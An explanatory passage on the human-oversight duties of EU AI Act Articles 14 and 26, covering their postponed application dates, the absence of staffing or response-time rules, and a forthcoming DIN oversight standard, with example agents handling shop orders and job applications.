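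The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or reverse its output. They also need a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". For the shop's orders, a button that froze the agent halfway through the switch would not meet that requirement.

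The European Commission's *Article 26* requires *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and generally keep its logs for at least six months.

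Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so late technical standards won't delay them again. Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

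The two articles set no maximum length for a watch, no ratio of supervisors to agents and no response time. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, but their other legal duties still apply, so employment law on working hours and rest limits the roster.

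People must be able to oversee the job-application agent while it is in use, which seems to rule out a night when everyone is asleep with their phones off. But the text doesn't require anyone to be watching, so standby would probably be acceptable if the risk were low enough. Whether a 20-minute response is fast enough would depend on what the agent could do to an applicant in that time. A provider could settle this by specifying a response time in its instructions, which the deployer would then have to follow.

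A European standard on human oversight may add more detail. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is an English version of the draft from DIN, Germany's standards body. Its table of contents lists separate clauses on reaction time, overload, intervention after an alert, continuous monitoring, moving to a safe state, and cases where a person can't intervene in real time. DIN published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, so the wording may still change. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on how to apply both articles.
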